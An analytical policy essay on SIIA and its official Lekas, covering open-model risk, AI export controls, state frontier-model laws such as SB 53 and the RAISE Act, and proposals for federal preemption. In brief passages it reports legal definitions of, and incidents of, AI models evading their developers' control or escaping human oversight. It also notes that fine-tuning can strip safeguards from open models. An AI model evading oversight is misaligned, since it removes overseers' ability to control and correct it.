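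SIIA wanted policymakers to judge each model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that its release would add. SIIA took this idea from a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. An assessor first identifies a threat and considers how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor then looks for evidence that an open model makes the threat worse and considers how hard the added risk would be to counter.

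Based on the evidence available in early 2024, SIIA considered the added cybersecurity risk from open models speculative and thought these models gave would-be biological attackers no more help than an internet search. It took fake intimate images more seriously and urged Congress to make creating and sharing them a crime. These judgments applied to the models of the time, and SIIA acknowledged that capabilities and safeguards were constantly changing.

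Judging each case separately avoids treating a small, harmless model like a dangerous one. But the judgment has to be right before release because, as SIIA acknowledged, once the weights are public a developer cannot "claw them back." SIIA expected developers and the companies that adapt their models to make these assessments. It did not explain who would overrule a developer that underestimated the danger.

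SIIA accepted direct government oversight for models that met a narrow definition of "dual-use". It argued that even a very large model should not qualify if its safeguards made it extremely difficult to modify for dangerous purposes. Under the order, models could qualify despite such safeguards, but SIIA thought this clause had to be read alongside the requirement that a model be dangerous or easy to make so. Even on that reading, many powerful open-weight models might qualify, since users can often remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

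In the filing, SIIA also opposed compute thresholds, arguing that thresholds should depend on "qualitative metrics rather than FLOPs", or counts of arithmetic operations. By October, when Lekas commented on the reporting rule, SIIA was asking BIS to count operations consistently rather than abandon the threshold. SIIA may have changed its mind, or it may have decided that a threshold was tolerable for a rule that only required reports.

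### Export controls

SIIA took a firmer line on government proposals to restrict access to AI. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill introduced in 2024, would have strengthened federal power to control exports of AI systems. SIIA opposed a licensing regime for models, arguing that it would weaken American companies and help their foreign competitors. Instead of licences, it preferred reporting and testing through the process under Biden's order and reviews by the AI Safety Institute.

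In December 2024, five trade associations wrote to the White House about a draft rule that would cap exports of advanced AI chips to many countries. Their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), warned that the caps would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. The associations wrote that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, to comply. They also doubted that BIS had the staff to run a global licensing system and objected that it had not properly consulted industry.

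These objections were practical as well as commercial. A company can't easily obtain its competitors' sales figures, and a cap is hard to enforce without them. The argument about China was less certain because it depended on whether Chinese suppliers could provide enough good chips to replace American ones, and the letter included no figures on this.

BIS published the regulation, known as the AI diffusion rule, on January 13, 2025. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of advanced closed models, as the law firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) explains. The coalition letter had not mentioned weights, so SIIA's clearest statement on licensing models remains its opposition to the ENFORCE Act. BIS began rescinding the diffusion rule on May 13, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim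 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

In June 2026, Commerce went further and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting them or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw public access. SIIA's argument against the ENFORCE Act seems to apply to this order too, but no public statement on it from SIIA or Lekas has come to light.

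## Why does he want Congress to override state frontier-model laws?

Lekas wants Congress to replace state frontier-model laws with a single set of federal duties because he thinks the safety of these models is a national matter. His case is strongest on national security, where the federal government has classified information and specialist testers that states lack. His argument that state rules conflict is weaker, because New York has aligned its law with California's. Congress has also moved away from his position. None of the three main frontier-model bills before it in December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

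### State laws after SB 1047

In May 2024, Colorado passed SB 205, the first broad state law on private companies' use of AI. It covers AI systems used in high-risk decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The developers of these systems and the businesses using them must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Colorado's law was close to the use-based regulation that Lekas preferred, but SIIA had reservations. In *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, it asked whether the law would burden small businesses too heavily, whether its requirements were workable and whether the state could oversee them. When legislators returned to the law in August 2025, SIIA opposed an amendment that it said would make providers liable for decisions they had no part in. Lekas had made much the same complaint about downstream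 use against SB 1047.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and called for a federal law to supersede it, according to a letter from Rep. Evans's office. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and the state published a revised policy framework that March, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

SIIA doesn't oppose every state AI law. In October 2025, SIIA applauded Newsom for signing SB 243, which sets safeguards for companion chatbots.

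New York's RAISE Act was much closer to SB 1047. In May 2025, SIIA and eight other signers sent legislative leaders a letter, published by R Street Institute as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to audits and testing before release, and to liability for "the myriad ways third parties might misuse the technology". Lekas himself objected that year to the bill's definitions of "critical harm" and "safety incident". The legislature passed the bill in June, and in July SIIA asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, warning that it could drive AI development out of New York.

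The bill defined "critical harm" more tightly than "safety incident." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is a high bar. The version that passed counted harm by a criminal only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the crime. That largely answers the charge that developers would be liable for misuse they could not foresee. A safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Engineers could disagree about whether an odd test result met that description, and they would have had 72 hours to report it.

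### Why SB 53 was easier to accept

Lekas called SB 53 a vast improvement on SB 1047, though he had reservations about its threshold and its protection of trade secrets. The main differences are in what the law makes a developer do:

| | SB 1047, as passed | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those training models with over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
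| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write and follow a safety protocol | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation |

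SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A developer publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and faces a penalty if it misleads people or ignores that framework. A court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took enough care, which removes most of what Lekas had objected to in 2024. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

His reservations have some basis. A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, although the law requires a state department to recommend updates every year. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain each redaction in general terms and keep the unredacted version for five years.

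But Lekas praised SB 53 only after SIIA had tried to stop it. During the 2025 session, SIIA worked against the bill with a group led by the California Chamber of Commerce, publicly opposed it and asked Newsom to veto it. Newsom signed it on September 29, and Lekas's essay appeared in October. He was comparing the new law with a bill he had thought unworkable, so calling it an improvement did not mean that he supported it. He may also have seen a use for it, since SIIA described the essay as an argument that SB 53 should be a catalyst for a national framework. A disclosure law is a more comfortable starting point for the industry than a duty of care.

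SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. BSA (2026) described the amendments as a deliberate effort to bring the act closer to California's law. They are based on SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but keep the act's 72-hour deadline. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

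### False security

In his October essay, Lekas makes four arguments against state frontier-model laws. One is that they give the public a false sense of security, because they target catastrophic risk and do little about the harms people are more likely to face. Newsom had used the phrase "false sense of security" in his SB 1047 veto, but he was worried about small models.

That is true of SB 53 alone, but Newsom signed the chatbot law within weeks, and the state's laws on fraud, discrimination and privacy still apply to companies that use AI. The argument also counts against Lekas's own proposal. If a state law on catastrophic risk misleads people about their safety, a federal law on the same risk presumably would too.

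Lekas also shortens SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk when he quotes it. The statute covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
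- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The shortened version leaves out models that evade control. Without that item, the law looks like an addition to the rules on weapons and crime that federal agencies already enforce. Loss of control is different because there may be no criminal to prosecute, and only the developer may know it has happened. It has also become less hypothetical. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about "recent incidents of AI models escaping human oversight", some of which had involved cybercrime.

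### State resources

Lekas also thinks these laws misuse state resources. States have limited budgets and few AI specialists, and an official who reads a frontier developer's safety report could instead be investigating AI-assisted fraud, for example.

SB 53 requires little of this work, though. Developers do the testing and write the reports, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives them, and the attorney general can sue. The most expensive part may be CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, but it depends on funding from the legislature and has little to do with regulating developers. New York will spend more, because the amended RAISE Act creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

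The complaint about duplication is weaker because no federal agency is already collecting the same information. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule never took effect, and Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. A state that closed its reporting system now would save some money but lose information that no federal law requires developers to provide.

### One model, many states

The essay's argument about fragmentation has the most support in the industry. A developer trains one model and offers it across the country, so a change made to satisfy one state affects users in every state. Lekas and Abbate had already warned in a 2025 article that a patchwork of state rules would harm consumers and small businesses. The May 2025 letter on the RAISE Act said New York would become "a de facto national regulator".

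Lekas also argued that states have limited power to regulate activity beyond their borders. They do, but the Supreme Court read those limits narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. The Court still ruled against the pork producers who challenged the law, holding that a state law's practical effects elsewhere do not generally make it unconstitutional. It noted that the producers had not accused California of favouring its own farmers.

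Frontier developers might fare better in court than the pork producers did. Six of the nine justices kept a test under which courts can strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, and five thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. A writer for Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that frontier AI differs from pork because a farmer can build separate pens for the California market, while training a second frontier model could cost a billion dollars.

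This point would be stronger against a state that told developers how to train their models, because SB 53 requires documents, and a company can publish the same framework for every state. In that respect, SB 53 requires less of companies outside California than the pork law, which forced farmers to change their product. The argument fits the RAISE Act's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models better, since a developer would have struggled to release a model everywhere except New York.

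The two laws also conflict less than they might have. Where they differ, as on the deadline for reporting incidents, a developer can obey both by following the stricter rule. That is still a burden, and the laws could diverge further if either state amends its own or other states pass theirs. According to Just Security, 38 states have adopted nearly 100 AI measures, but most AI measures have nothing to do with training frontier models, so this total is a poor measure of how fragmented frontier regulation is. For now, Lekas is warning about a patchwork that could form, and Congress is entitled to act on that warning because *Ross* left it free to set a national rule.

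### National-security expertise

Finally, Lekas argues that states lack expertise in national security. A tester may need classified knowledge of how biological weapons work to judge whether a model gives real help to someone building one, and a state emergency office is unlikely to have that knowledge. Federal agencies can also compare a model's abilities with intelligence about hostile groups and share the results with allies. BSA makes a similar point. Lekas's years at the Defense Department and the AI commission give him some authority on this subject.

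It is a good reason for federal testing but a weaker one for removing state disclosure laws, because these don't require California or New York to run such tests. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule instead of the state's. A state needs some expertise to notice that a company's report is evasive. A federal agency would probably notice sooner, but it would first need a legal right to the report.

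### What Lekas proposes

Under the proposal in his essay and the December 2025 roadmap that followed, Congress would set baseline duties for frontier developers and expressly preempt state laws on frontier models. States would keep their general laws, which also apply to AI, and could decide how their own agencies use it.

A moratorium, by contrast, stops states from regulating without replacing their rules. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, called the measure unprecedented because of its scope and because no federal AI policy came with it. Congress has used preemption to reduce regulation before. LawAI cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating fares and routes because Congress had decided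 to rely on competition. Congress had made no such decision about AI in 2025.

SIIA did not clearly take a side on the moratorium. It reported issuing a statement "expressing our support for national, uniform rules", which is a reason to want preemption but not an endorsement of preemption without rules. SIIA has also sought broader preemption than Lekas's essay, which on its own might suggest that the association wanted to displace only a couple of frontier laws. In comments to the Justice Department in late summer 2025, SIIA advocated federal preemption to deal with fragmented state laws on privacy, AI and content moderation.

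The Trump administration had been pursuing the same goal with less attention to what would replace state laws. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) reported that Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to review state AI laws and potentially challenge them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so Trump also asked officials in the order to draft recommendations for Congress. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes the resulting March 2026 framework, which covered seven areas, including child protection, intellectual property and preemption of certain state laws.

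### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which looked more like Lekas's bargain. It combined duties for large frontier developers with a three-year override of state rules on AI development. Neither SIIA nor Lekas appears to have taken a public position on the draft.

The draft would have preempted more state laws than his proposal. Its federal duties were for frontier developers, but its preemption covered the development of any AI model. In a letter quoted by StateScoop, a coalition of state lawmakers complained that the draft would override state protections without replacing them. That complaint overlooks the frontier duties, but it fairly describes what would have happened to laws about other models. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, those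 laws included a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall, and he wanted Congress to fix it. Others didn't want Congress to trade preemption for a federal framework at all. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from several groups, acknowledged that some provisions were worthwhile but argued that Congress could pass those "on their own merits". Some conservatives disliked preemption too, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

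### A floor or a ceiling

Lekas's opponents mostly agree with him that Congress should regulate frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed SIIA's 2025 letter defending NIST. In its own September 2026 letter, the group asked for mandatory federal standards and independent audits, joined by signers including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But the signers wanted federal law to be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

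A federal floor would not give Lekas the uniformity he wants, because any state could go beyond it. A federal ceiling would, but the public would then depend entirely on Congress to get the standard right and keep it up to date. That is a serious risk, since models change in months and Congress often takes years to act. If Congress set weak duties, a state that saw a new danger could do nothing about it. A floor also has a drawback, because a badly drafted law in one large state could still affect a model that everyone uses.

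His plan to leave general state law in place does not fully address the concern. Just Security argues that the industry has already made this case and lost, since legislators in most states have concluded that existing law is not enough for AI. General law usually works after someone has been hurt and can bring a claim. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't require a developer to explain in advance how it would stop a model from escaping its control.

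Lekas reasonably answers that federal duties would do this instead, but that works only if Congress enacts the duties and the preemption together. Opponents have reason to want a guarantee that it will. By November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt at preemption through the annual defence bill, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. A letter released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025) objected to freezing state safeguards while there were "no meaningful federal protections in place".

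### Congress in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

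Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, and there are now two other proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

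None has become law, and none would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They also expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January. Lekas asked for federal duties in exchange for an end to state frontier laws. The industry may now get federal duties stricter than SB 53's while the state laws remain.
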